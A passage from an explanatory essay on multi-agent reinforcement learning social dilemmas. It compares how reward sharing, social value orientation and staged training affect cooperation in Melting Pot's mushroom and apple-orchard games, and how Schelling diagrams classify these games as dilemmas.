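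If nothing else changed, the collapse between four and five agents would mean that picking one apple too many leaves the group with between four and five fewer apples later. But adding players to a fixed map also lets the group pick faster and makes a rival more likely to reach the last apple first. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Selfishness can't account for all of the gap between one agent and seven, because the agents also fail to coordinate. In principle, seven agents could always match the harvest of one, since six could stand in a corner while the seventh picked apples sustainably. They did not manage this even when Willis and colleagues made them share their rewards equally, which removed any reason to compete.

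A second experiment provides better evidence of selfishness. Willis and colleagues took agents that had already learned to harvest alone and put them directly into the full seven-player game, skipping the stages in between. With only their own rewards, the agents still didn't settle into cooperation. They adapted to a situation in which an apple left behind often went to someone else. Ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the agents had practised in an orchard where conserving apples increased their rewards.

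### Why beginners eat red mushrooms

In the mushroom game, total return rose with each player that Willis and colleagues added in stages. This is weak evidence of restraint, because more players can eat more mushrooms, and eating makes new ones grow. But agents trained in stages also ate more of the mushrooms that benefit the group than agents that started directly in a five-player game, which ate almost only red mushrooms and earned less. In Guo and colleagues' version, return was similarly lower with individual rewards (232) than with a common reward (398).

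The difference comes from the reward a green mushroom gives when an agent first encounters it. The eater's share shrinks as the group grows, so a lone agent gets twice as much from a green as from a red. Green first gives its eater less than red in the third stage, with three players, when the gap is about 0.33. The gap rises to 0.5 with four players and 0.6 with five. By the third stage, the agents have had 36 million steps in which green was at least as good as red.

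An agent that starts in the five-player game faces the full loss of 0.6 from its first meal. It also has to stand still while it digests a green. The compensation comes later, when other agents eat the new greens that its meal produced and it gains another 0.4 for each one. This reward may come many steps after the meal that led to it, which makes temporal credit assignment hard.

The compensation also depends on what the other players do. Under the three-spore rule, a green meal produces 1.2 new greens on average. Let *q* be the chance that another player eats a given green before it spoils, and let *G* be the total reward that one agent eventually gets from a green meal, counting the later meals that follow from it. Then

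$$G=0.4+1.2\,q\,G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G=\frac{0.4}{1-1.2q}\quad\text{for } q<\tfrac{5}{6}$$

If the agent eats a red instead, it gets 1 right away, and there is still a chance *q* that another agent eats the green it left. Green is the better choice when *G* > 1 + *qG*, or *q* < 3/4. This ignores discounting and digestion time, which favour red, and the extra reds that follow from green meals, which favour green.

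At the start of training in a five-player game, the agents wander at random and many greens spoil, so *q* is probably low. Reds therefore look better, and as the agents learn to eat them, *q* falls further. In the staged training, each new group includes agents that already eat greens, so the later rewards are more likely to arrive. An agent can then keep eating greens for selfish reasons, even after eating one red has become more rewarding than eating one green.

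Staging may also help by giving agents more practice, since they have trained for 90 million steps by the end of the fifth stage. Agents trained in stages may still earn less reward than the group could. Willis and colleagues suspect that they eat too few blues, which never reward the agent that eats them.

### A failure to learn or a selfish choice?

Willis and colleagues consider eating only reds a mistake even for a selfish agent, because it would earn more by switching to the behaviour learned in the staged training. Madhushani and colleagues compare the game to Chicken, where the best selfish choice depends on what the others do. A selfish agent should eat reds when the others eat greens or blues, but it should eat greens when the others all eat reds, because otherwise the mushrooms run out.

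The earlier example of a map with 20 reds and five steps between meals shows why. If all five players eat only reds, each gets a reward of 16 in about 80 steps, and then the reds are gone. Suppose one of them eats only greens for 1,000 steps, freezing for ten steps after each and always reaching the next within five. It eats about 67 greens and gets a reward of about 27. Its meals also release enough new reds for the other four to get about 97 each, including their shares of the reward from the greens. The green-eater gets much less than the others, but more than the 16 it would have got by eating only reds too.

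An agent that understands the game perfectly may still begin with reds if it heavily discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 16 units that arrive in the first 80 steps are worth about 11 at the start, while the 27 units spread over 1,000 steps are worth only about 2.7.

Discounting can't justify ignoring greens after the reds have gone. At that point, eating a green gives the agent a reward of 0.4 and leads to more mushrooms, without making it give up any other food. Even an impatient, completely selfish agent should switch before the last greens spoil. If it lets them disappear, it has failed to learn a behavior that would have increased its own reward.

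In the orchard, an agent that takes the last apple may be making its best choice, since a rival will probably take the apple if it doesn't. More training might not change this behavior. In the mushroom game, agents can learn to eat green mushrooms without any change to their rewards if they first encounter these mushrooms in a group of agents small enough for the benefit to be obvious.

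## Do agents hold back when their rewards are tied together?

Agents usually hold back if they share enough of their rewards. In the apple orchard, they mostly stop stripping the trees once another player's apple counts about half as much to them as their own. In the mushroom game, sharing rewards helps agents that start with no experience, but not agents that have already learned to eat green mushrooms through staged training.

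### Keeping a share and giving away the rest

The simplest way to tie rewards together is a common reward, where every agent learns from the group's total. If *r<sub>j</sub>* is the reward player *j* gets from the game at one step, each of the *n* agents learns from

$$U_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Reward exchange is a fixed rule by which each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others:

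$$U_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

An agent is purely self-interested when *s* = 1. Everyone gets an equal share of the total when *s* = 1/*n*, which has the same effect as a common reward. Exchange only moves reward between players, so it changes the reward each agent learns from without changing the group's total.

Suppose five players use this rule and one of them keeps a third of its reward. If it eats a red mushroom, it ends up with 0.33 and each of the others gets 0.17. If it eats a green one, all five receive 0.4. The eater gives away two thirds of this and gets the same amount back from the others, so it still has 0.4. The table gives the eater's reward after the exchange.

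| Share kept, *s* | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (individual reward) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1/5 (common reward) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A green mushroom gives the eater more than a red one once *s* falls below 0.4. This agrees with Willis and colleagues' general result for public goods. If a fund multiplies contributions by *k* and splits them among *n* players, a player gains by contributing when *s* is below *k*/*n*. A green mushroom doubles what the eater gives up, so *k* is 2, and with five players the threshold is 2/5.

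Blue overtakes red slightly sooner, at about 0.43. An agent that considered only the immediate reward would therefore switch from reds to blues as *s* fell, and would never choose green first. Greens are still useful because they take less time to digest than blues and, under the three-spore rule, more than replace themselves.

### Weighing others' rewards by an angle

Social value orientation (SVO) is a psychology term for how a person prefers to divide things between themselves and others. For a learning agent, SVO is an angle that sets how much the agent weighs others' rewards against its own. Researchers have used two formulas for it, and the same angle can mean different things in each.

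Madhushani and colleagues use a weighted sum, where θ is the agent's angle and *r̄*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the mean reward of the other players:

$$\hat r_i=r_i\cos\theta_i+\bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, and at 90° only the others' rewards do. At a negative angle, the agent gains when the others lose.

This formula is closely related to reward exchange, which gives an agent *s* times its own reward plus 1 − *s* times the others' mean. The two rules lead to the same preferences when tan θ = (1 − *s*)/*s*. With five players, a common reward corresponds to an angle of about 76°, so an agent at 75° values every player's reward, including its own, almost equally.

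The next table shows the weighted sum for one meal at each of the five angles that Madhushani and colleagues used in the mushroom game.

| SVO angle | Equivalent share kept | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | none | 0.97 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 75° | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Madhushani and colleagues trained five agents, one at each angle. In each episode, either all five played together or one agent played with copies of itself, with equal probability. They repeated the training with three seeds and, for comparison, trained groups of five ordinary selfish agents in the same way.

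The selfish agents ended up with similar diets, while the SVO agents' diets differed in the direction expected from the table. Agents with low or negative angles ate reds and even some oranges, and agents with high angles ate more greens and blues. The selfish groups serve as a control, because five agents trained together might have developed different diets even without any difference in their rewards.

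The orange meals are harder to explain. If eating an orange destroys five reds that the five players would have shared equally, the eater loses 1.1 (one red plus the penalty of 0.1) and each of the others loses 1. For an agent at −15°, the others' loss makes up for only about a quarter of its own. Eating the orange makes sense only if the agent expects to get few of those reds itself.

This experiment measured what agents ate, so it does not show how much a group earns when all its members share. Madhushani and colleagues wanted a varied set of bots to train another agent with, and they then tested that agent among others it had not met in training.

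### A target for how rewards should be split

The older formula comes from McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, and Guo and colleagues use it in SocialJax. It gives the agent a target angle and subtracts a penalty when the actual split of rewards misses that target:

$$\theta(R)=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),\qquad U_i=r_i-w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta(R)\big|$$

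The actual angle θ(*R*) is 0° if only the agent gets a reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others get one. The weight *w* determines how heavily the agent is penalized when this angle differs from its target.

This formula penalizes an agent at 0° whenever other players receive anything, whereas a self-interested agent would be indifferent to their rewards. If the agent eats a green mushroom, all five players get 0.4, so the split misses the target by 45°. If another player eats a red mushroom and the agent gets nothing, the split misses by 90°. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid benefiting others even when helping them would not reduce its own reward.

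A target of 45° favours equal rewards, even when the rewards are small. Seven agents that strip an orchard at the same speed meet this target perfectly. This probably explains why, in Guo and colleagues' results, the angle affects the group's return so differently in the two games.

| Target angle | Mushrooms | Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.94 | 79.71 |
| 22.5° | 51.26 | 68.96 |
| 45° | 291.55 | 68.28 |
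| 67.5° | 321.22 | 238.40 |
| 90° | 400.85 | 254.54 |

In the mushroom game, the return rises most between 22.5° and 45°. A green mushroom gives everyone the same reward, so it meets the 45° target exactly. In the orchard, agents at 45° do no better than agents at 0°, and the return rises only when the target is for the others to get more than the agent itself. McKee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own orchard. Groups at 45° had the most equal rewards of any they trained, but collected only about 13 percent more than groups at 0°.

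The return of 5.94 at 0° shouldn't be attributed to ordinary selfishness, since agents with plain individual rewards earned 232 in the same game. A group could reach 5.94 by eating just six reds. The 0° agents either ate very little or ate enough oranges to cancel out their gains, since each orange lowers the group's return by 1 in this version.

The range from 5.94 to 400.85 may also exaggerate the effect of the angle, because Guo and colleagues chose the penalty weight that worked best at 90° and used it at every other angle. Different weights might have worked better at those angles.

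### What sharing does to the returns in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues also tested reward exchange, which they describe with an exchange ratio instead of *s*. The ratio is what another player's reward is worth to an agent, divided by what the same reward is worth when the agent earns it. Calling the ratio ρ,

$$\rho=\frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A ratio of 0 means individual reward and a ratio of 1 means common reward. The share of its reward that an agent keeps at a given ratio depends on the number of players, because an agent in a larger group splits what it gives away among more recipients. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent keeps a third of its reward in the five-player mushroom game and a quarter in the seven-player orchard. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation.

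| Exchange ratio | *s*, five players | Mushrooms | *s*, seven players | Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 232 ± 5 | 1 | 67 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 342 ± 65 | 0.40 | 70 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 415 ± 11 | 0.25 | 283 ± 42 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 410 ± 11 | 0.18 | 393 ± 21 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 398 ± 1 | 0.14 | 420 ± 35 |

In the mushroom game, most of the gain comes from raising the sharing ratio from 0 to 0.5, and full sharing does slightly worse than 0.5. On the open orchard map, a ratio of 0.25 barely changes the return, which keeps rising all the way to full sharing. Guo and colleagues think this map requires so much sharing because no walls keep agents apart. On the closed map, where apples grow in separate rooms, a ratio of 0.25 raises the return from 71 to 191.

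The mushroom result at a ratio of 0.25 is surprising at first, because an agent keeps half its reward, so a red is still worth 0.5 to it and a green only 0.4. The greens that grow back may explain the result. Under the three-spore rule with individual rewards, they make up for the lost red only if the other agents eat more than three quarters of the available greens before they spoil. When agents keep half their reward, the others need to eat only more than half of them. The benefit of eating greens would then depend on whether the others also learn to eat them, which would fit the wide spread of returns at this ratio.

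Guo and colleagues counted the blue mushrooms the agents ate, which never reward the eater directly. The count rose from about 4 with individual rewards to 16 with the best exchange ratio and 20 with a common reward. The groups with a common reward were more generous but earned slightly less than those with the best exchange ratio. Blues take 20 steps to digest, so a group that eats too many can lose more reward from the delay than it gains from the mushrooms.

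Agents can also hold back too much in the orchard. Guo and colleagues counted the apples left on the open map and found about 1 with individual rewards, 24 with a common reward and 38 with SVO at 90°. The SVO agents collected only 255 apples, compared with 420 under a common reward. An altruistic agent may leave an apple for another agent even when picking it would do no harm, and if all the agents do this, apples go to waste.

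### How much sharing does the orchard need?

To find the least sharing that resolves a dilemma, Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share *s* of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. The lower this level, the stronger the temptation to act selfishly, and the more concern for others agents need to overcome it.

They deliberately started with seven agents that had learned to strip the orchard during staged training. They then lowered *s* step by step and trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes at each step. At *s* = 0.33, the average collective return over five runs was 295, with a standard deviation of 171. At 0.29, all five runs recovered, which raised the average to 540 and reduced the standard deviation to 45. Sharing more brought no further improvement, with returns of 510 at 0.25 and 524 at 0.22.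 They therefore estimate that the self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33.

In a seven-player game, *s* = 0.29 corresponds to an exchange ratio of 0.4, so an agent still values its own apple two and a half times as much as another player's. Moderate concern for each of the six others is enough to change the outcome, because together they bear most of the damage from overpicking.

Agents at a lower *s* have also trained for longer, so some of the recovery at 0.29 could be due to the extra practice. Willis and colleagues reduce this worry by testing agents that had only ever harvested alone. Those agents failed to cooperate in the full orchard with individual rewards, but they succeeded when they trained there at the self-interest level from the start.

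Agents that kept slightly more than this level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The figure of 0.29 therefore describes how much sharing it takes to undo selfish behaviour agents have already learned, and agents without that history can learn to cooperate with somewhat less.

Willis and colleagues' agents had fully recovered at a sharing ratio of 0.4, but even at 0.5 Guo and colleagues' agents earned only two thirds of what they earned with a common reward. The two experiments used different maps and training, so the exact threshold probably depends on the setup. Both found that harvests remain poor when agents share only a little and improve sharply at a ratio somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5.

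### Why the two mushroom experiments disagree

When Willis and colleagues applied the same procedure to the mushroom game, the group's return fell slightly as the agents shared more. This seems to contradict the rise from 232 to 415 in SocialJax, but the two experiments began with very different agents.

Guo and colleagues trained their agents from scratch in the full five-player game. Willis and colleagues began with agents from staged training, which had already learned to eat greens for selfish reasons. Reward exchange makes greens more attractive relative to reds, so it had little to correct in these agents. It also made each agent's own reward a smaller part of what the agent learned from, which Willis and colleagues suspect made good strategies harder to learn.

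The rules also differ in that reds take longer to digest in SocialJax, but this is unlikely to explain the larger gain there. Slower digestion should make greens more appealing even to selfish agents, leaving less for exchange to improve.

The amount and style of training are less likely to matter. The agents in SocialJax usually shared one neural network, while Willis and colleagues gave each agent its own, but Guo and colleagues compared the two setups and found nearly identical learning curves.

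The most direct test would be to apply exchange to agents that eat almost only reds in the original Melting Pot game. Willis and colleagues trained such agents for another comparison but applied exchange only to those trained in stages. If exchange changed the red-eaters' diet, the two results would be consistent, because sharing rewards and staged training would teach the same behaviour, and agents that had been through one would gain little from the other.

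### What full sharing costs

Even if sharing some reward helps, sharing all of it can make learning harder, because an agent has trouble telling which rewards its own actions produced. When seven players share a common reward, about six sevenths of each agent's reward comes from what the others collect.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this grows. Suppose every player's reward varies by the same amount and independently of the others'. The variation that comes from other players, relative to the variation that comes from the agent's own reward, is then

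$$\frac{(1-s)/\sqrt{n-1}}{s}=\rho\sqrt{n-1}$$

This is 0.4 × √6, or about 1, at the orchard's self-interest level and about 2.4 with a common reward. An agent can still learn under these conditions, but it needs more experience to detect the effect of any one action.

A common reward lowers returns most clearly in Clean Up, SocialJax's version of the river-cleaning game. Guo and colleagues found that agents earned 1,780 at an exchange ratio of 0.5 but only 970 with a common reward. Returns at 0.5 varied a lot between runs, but the gap is large.

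A common reward can also produce idle agents, even though an agent maximizing the total reward has no reason to be idle when its work would raise that total. An agent that does nothing still receives rewards from the others' work, and it may never learn that it could add to them.

Some idleness is useful, though, when an orchard has more pickers than it needs. Specialists can also look idle by one measure while doing essential work. In one of Willis and colleagues' Clean Up groups, reward exchange led one player to clean full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

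McKee and colleagues found a more extreme division of labour among altruists, in which most held back and a few specialised in collecting the rewards. They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which met in each episode, in an orchard with separate patches. Populations with every agent at 90° had a collective return of 1,553, compared with 588 at 0°. But their equality score, where 1 means that everyone earns the same, was only 0.29, compared with 0.90 at 0°.

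Populations with a mixture of angles avoided some of this. Those averaging 75° had a return of 1,168 in the orchard, lower than that of the pure altruists, but an equality score of 0.76. Across all the mixed populations, the median agent earned 27.8 on average, compared with 15.8 in the uniform ones.

McKee and colleagues also looked at individual behaviour in one mixed population. Agents with higher angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from other agents, which spread the picking over more patches. Leaving the last apple is more direct evidence of restraint than a high return, because a selfish agent has an incentive to take it.

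### Who decides how much to share?

In all these experiments, researchers set the amount of sharing. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let a process modelled on natural selection set it instead. Each agent had a small neural network that turned all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward for itself. The agents learned within their lifetimes, and successful reward networks spread through the population.

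When each agent had its own reward network and played with random partners, selection favoured the networks that helped their own agents. These networks became mostly selfish and improved results only moderately in Harvest and not at all in Cleanup. In another experiment, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, and selection favoured the networks whose groups earned the most. These agents did as well as those that Hughes and colleagues had given a hand-designed penalty for unequal rewards.

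The two games also produced different reward networks. In Cleanup, agents only needed to value others' rewards, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex rule, perhaps one that also discouraged overpicking. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best balance between individual and group reward is hard to predict for a new game. Their results also suggest that agents judged only by their own success would not adopt generous rules on their own. Willis and colleagues assume this problem is already solved, because their agents commit to a fixed exchange before playing. They suggest that fishing nations could do the same by agreeing to share part of their profits.

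A central planner could instead adjust the sharing as conditions change. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 people in a network who could contribute to their own and their neighbours' resource pools, and who tended to copy neighbours that were doing better. When each pool was split equally, cooperation fell to nearly zero, because people who contributed nothing kept their own resources and still received a share. Splitting pools in proportion to contributions kept about half the people cooperating, but those without enough resources to contribute stayed permanently poor. A planner trained by reinforcement learning raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent over 200 steps in networks with a few highly connected people, but did less well on some unfamiliar networks over 20,000 steps.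 A simpler rule based on the planner's decisions did better in those tests. It mixed equal and proportional shares according to how much the people around each pool had and how well connected the pool's owner was.

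## Is the mushroom game a social dilemma?

Agapiou and colleagues describe Externality Mushrooms as a social dilemma. But in the only experiment that measured this in the original game, agents that had learned to eat green mushrooms generally earned more for themselves than agents that ate almost only red ones. Whether that rules out a dilemma depends on the definition and on which agents a researcher compares, and three teams have reached three different conclusions.

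### Two definitions

Both definitions in use require a researcher to first classify some policies as cooperating and others as defecting. Leibo and colleagues did this by setting two cut-offs on a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam. Policies between the cut-offs count as neither. In the mushroom game, the share of red mushrooms in an agent's diet would be a natural measure.

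Let *C*(*x*) be the average reward of an agent that cooperates when *x* of the other players cooperate, and *D*(*x*) its average reward if it defects instead. In a game with *N* players, *k* of whom cooperate, the group's total reward is

$$W(k)=k\,C(k-1)+(N-k)\,D(k)$$

The table compares the fear-and-greed definition by Hughes and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues adopted for SocialJax, with the rising-total definition by Willis and colleagues.

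| Requirement | Fear-and-greed definition | Rising-total definition |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect | *C*(*N*−1) > *D*(0) | *C*(*N*−1) > *D*(0) |
| A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors | *C*(*N*−1) > *C*(0) | not required |
| Defecting is tempting | *D*(*x*) > *C*(*x*) when *x* is small (fear), large (greed) or both | *D*(*x*) > *C*(*x*) for at least one *x* |
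| Every switch to cooperating helps the group | not required | *W*(*k*+1) > *W*(*k*) for every *k* |

As in two-player games, a game with only greed resembles Chicken, one with only fear resembles the Stag Hunt, and one with both resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on dilemmas between unequal players, uses these names the same way.

The rising-total requirement excludes some games that most people would call dilemmas. In one version of Chicken that Madhushani and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each, but if one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. The pair therefore earns 6 if both cooperate and 7 if only one does. Leibo and colleagues' definition for two players would also exclude this game, because it requires two cooperators to earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. Hughes and colleagues left that requirement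 out when they extended the definition to larger groups.

Individual and group interests can conflict even when the group's total reward doesn't always rise as more agents cooperate. In the orchard that Perolat and colleagues studied, every agent gained by using the time-out beam, but the group earned the most when some agents, rather than none, used it.

### Building and reading a Schelling diagram

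To draw a Schelling diagram for a five-player game, a researcher trains both kinds of policy, stops their learning, and runs many episodes with each of the six possible mixes, from no cooperators to five. The diagram plots *C*(*x*) and *D*(*x*) as two curves. Comparing the curves at the same *x* shows whether an agent would do better by cooperating or defecting, given what the others are doing.

The numbers in the next table come from the invented map used earlier. It starts with 20 reds and has five steps between meals, a ten-step freeze after each green, and three red spores per meal. Episodes last 1,000 steps, each player eats only one colour, and greens never run short. Eating green counts as cooperating.

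| Other players eating green, *x* | Reward for eating red, *D*(*x*) | Reward for eating green, *C*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 27 |
| 1 | 97 | 53 |
| 2 | 213 | 80 |
| 3 | 280 | 107 |
| 4 | 307 | 133 |

An agent earns more by eating red as long as at least one other agent eats green, which keeps new reds growing. If nobody else eats green, the reds soon run out, and the agent earns more by eating green. The game therefore has greed without fear, as in Chicken. Each agent also earns far more when all five eat green (133) than when all five eat red (16), so this invented game is a social dilemma under the fear-and-greed definition.

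The mushroom game fails the rising-total definition of a social dilemma. As the number of green-eaters goes from zero to five, the group's total goes from 80 to 413, 747, 800, 733 and 667. The total falls after the third green-eater because the remaining red-eaters can't eat red mushrooms as fast as they appear.

Even so, this group would earn much less if its players were selfish. They would settle on a single green-eater, because that player would drop from 27 to 16 by switching to reds, and each of the others would drop from 97 to 53 by switching to greens. Together they would earn 413, about half of the 800 they could have earned. Individual and group interests can therefore conflict even in a game that fails Willis and colleagues' test.

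A Schelling diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines as the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than they would if everyone defected. In the invented game, the minimum is one, because a lone cooperator earns 27 and each player earns 16 if everyone defects. In SocialJax's Clean Up, apples don't grow unless at least three players clean. Dilemmas with larger minimum coalitions generally take more coordination to resolve.

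The formula for fear in Hughes and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. Its condition is that defectors earn more than cooperators when the group contains few cooperators, which compares two agents in the same group. In the invented game with one green-eater, the red-eaters get 97 and the green-eater gets 27. That comparison looks like fear, but the green-eater would get only 16 by eating red too. Hughes and colleagues also describe fear in words, as agents preferring mutual defection to being exploited, which fits the comparison of the curves. Guo and colleagues repeat the formula but discuss what an agent would prefer to do, so they probably compared the curves as well.

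### Three verdicts

Madhushani and colleagues compare the mushroom game to Chicken, where the best choice is the opposite of what the others do. They base the comparison on the mushroom game's rules and did not check it with a Schelling diagram. The invented numbers follow the same logic.

Willis and colleagues ran 225 episodes for each mix of policies. The group's total reward was highest with four cooperators and one defector, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. They also found that agents were generally better off cooperating, and concluded that eating green mushrooms is the best strategy even for a purely selfish agent. This fits their earlier result that sharing rewards did not help agents that had already learned to eat green mushrooms.

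"Generally" allows for an exception. For the total reward to be highest with one defector, 4*C*(3) + *D*(4) must be greater than 5*C*(4). Then either the lone defector earned more than it would have by cooperating, or its defection raised the average reward of the other four. The first case is greed, and the mushroom game could then count as a dilemma under the fear-and-greed definition on the same evidence.

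Guo and colleagues ran 30 episodes in their own version of the game and reported fear, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected. If all the others cooperated, it did better by cooperating. These payoffs match a Stag Hunt, but the paper's table of games and their matching classic dilemmas lists the mushroom game under Chicken, where an agent should do better by cooperating if others defect.

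The two descriptions can't both be right for the same policies. The diagram is probably more reliable, because it is based on measured rewards and the table conflicts with the diagrams for other games too. For example, the table lists Coop Mining, where players must work together to mine gold, as a Stag Hunt, but Guo and colleagues report that its diagram mainly shows greed.

### Why the verdicts differ

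The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. A game like Chicken can fail the rising-total test, so Madhushani and colleagues could be right about the incentives even though Willis and colleagues are right that the game fails their test. But different definitions can't explain why Guo and colleagues found that cooperating among defectors lowers an agent's reward, while Willis and colleagues found that cooperating generally raises it.

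The difference between 30 and 225 episodes is also unlikely to be the cause. Running more episodes gives a more precise average for the policies being tested, but it can't show whether another training run would produce policies that behave differently. Willis and colleagues took their cooperators from one of their five runs.

A better explanation is that the two teams chose very different cooperators. Guo and colleagues' cooperators had trained on a common reward, so they valued everyone's reward equally. Willis and colleagues' cooperators had learned to eat greens for selfish reasons during the staged training. The defectors in both experiments were selfish agents trained without those stages.

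Willis and colleagues were therefore comparing two groups of selfish agents, one of which had learned what greens are worth, so it isn't surprising that this group usually earned more. Their diagram is good evidence that eating only reds is a mistake, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent that understands the game would be tempted to exploit the others.

Guo and colleagues' cooperators had no reason to put their own reward first, and groups trained this way ate many more blues than selfish groups did. The cooperators had also trained only with one another, so they had no practice dealing with agents that ate mostly reds. The fear in their diagram may show that agents lose reward by giving freely to defectors, without showing that they lose reward by eating greens.

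Poor training could distort either result. A more skilful defector than Willis and colleagues' red-eaters might eat greens when needed and otherwise eat the reds produced when other players ate greens. If such an agent earned more than the cooperators, the mushroom game would look much more like a dilemma.

According to the online documentation for SocialJax, a Schelling diagram can prove that a game is a social dilemma but can't prove that it isn't, because agents may not learn the best actions. I agree that a diagram can't rule out a dilemma, and this limit applies to Willis and colleagues' verdict. The claim that it can prove one is true only in a narrow sense, since cooperators that play badly can make cooperating look less rewarding than it is.

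The rules may matter as well. In SocialJax, eating a red mushroom also freezes the eater. When the invented game uses SocialJax's digestion times and nothing else changes, the total rises with every extra green-eater, from 80 to 500, so the game passes the test it failed before. If the map also started with more than 25 reds instead of 20, an agent among four red-eaters would earn more by eating red too, and the game would meet the fear condition.

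The invented game still differs from Guo and colleagues' result in that a player gains by eating red when all the others eat green. This may be because its greens never run short. If greens are limited, a player gains more from eating one when the others will eat the greens that grow back, which makes eating green most attractive when the others eat green, as in a Stag Hunt. But the danger of running out of reds makes eating green most attractive when the others eat red, as in Chicken. The balance between these effects depends on the starting stock, digestion times and regrowth, which could all differ between versions.

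The choice of cooperators is the best-supported explanation, because both teams describe how they trained their agents, and the difference predicts which team would find that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward. The rules are another plausible cause, but neither team tested the same agents under both versions.

### The orchard passes the test

Willis and colleagues' test of the apple orchard is easier to interpret. The cooperators and defectors both started as agents that had learned to harvest alone. In the full game, the defectors then trained on their own rewards and the cooperators on shared ones, so they differed mainly in what they gained by leaving apples to regrow.

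The defectors typically took the last apple in a patch, and the cooperators were more restrained. The group's total rose with every extra cooperator, but each agent earned more by defecting, no matter how many others cooperated. All seven did better when everyone cooperated than when everyone defected. The orchard therefore meets every condition of the stricter definition, and both fear and greed are incentives to defect in it.

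Guo and colleagues also found fear, but not greed, in the orchard. On their open map, a single defector severely reduced the other players' returns by taking the last apples in the patches. The defector also loses food this way, which may be why it would have done better to cooperate when everyone else did. On the closed map, where the apples are in two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to do severe damage.

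*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used one language model, GPT-6-Luna, for both cooperators and defectors. Cooperators were told to care about the whole group and defectors only about their own score, and the instructions were otherwise the same. Each mix of roles was run for three episodes of five trials, with up to 400 steps per trial. In an orchard whose detailed rules the agents had to discover, an agent always earned more by defecting, however many others cooperated. A similar version of Clean Up had greed but no fear. Fear was absent because a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than agents did when all of them were defectors.

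These three experiments gave different results on whether the orchard shows greed, but in all of them it was a dilemma. Because the agents were very different, this agreement is more convincing than any single diagram would be. The mushroom game has no comparable set of results.

### An experiment that would decide

Having one model play both roles avoids comparing a skilled agent with an unskilled one, and the same method would work in the mushroom game. Another option is to change the environment so that agents have to cooperate or defect, as Hughes and colleagues did. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to clean.

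In the mushroom game, researchers could stop some agents from eating red mushrooms and others from eating greens or blues. Each agent would still learn to maximize its own reward from the mushrooms it was allowed to eat. A green-eater would then have no reason to give anything away, and a red-eater would have time to learn to live well on reds.

The most decisive experiment would train one agent only on its own reward, alongside four agents that have known diets and no longer learn. The learning agent should start with staged training, so that it already knows what greens are worth. Researchers should then record what it eats with each set of partners, which wouldn't require labeling any agent a cooperator.

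If the fifth agent mostly eats green whatever the others do, choosing between red and green isn't a dilemma. If it eats red among green-eaters and green among red-eaters, the game is like Chicken. If it eats what most of the others eat, the game is like a Stag Hunt, and if it always eats red, the game is like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeating the experiment under both sets of rules would show how much the result depends on them.

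Madhushani and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They trained a selfish agent with partners with a range of diets. They reported how its behaviour changed with its partner in their two-player games, but reported only its scores in the mushroom game.

### Foresight or sacrifice?

An agent that eats a green mushroom shows restraint, because it passes up a larger immediate reward. But if the greens and reds that grow back more than make up for the loss, the agent has learned how mushrooms grow without sacrificing anything, and a completely selfish agent could learn the same thing.

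How much an agent gains or loses by eating greens also depends on what the others eat. In the invented game, an agent among four red-eaters gains 11 by choosing greens, while an agent among four green-eaters loses 174. Two agents with identical diets can therefore have very different incentives, and counting the greens they eat won't distinguish them.

Eating blues is better evidence of generosity, because the eater gets no direct reward and spends longer digesting. But eating a blue can also produce new reds and greens that the eater may find later. In the orchard, Willis and colleagues found that an agent earned less reward by showing restraint, however many others cooperated, so an agent that leaves the last apple when rivals are present is probably giving up reward for the group's benefit.

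## How do the resident and visitor tests work?

Melting Pot tests whether trained agents can cope with players they have never met. A researcher trains a group of agents, called the focal population, on a substrate, which is a game world and its rules without the players. The researcher then freezes the agents, so that they stop learning, and has them play the same game with pre-trained bots, called the background population. A scenario combines one substrate with one background population and fixes how many players come from each population. The focal agents outnumber the bots in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode.

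### From training to a score

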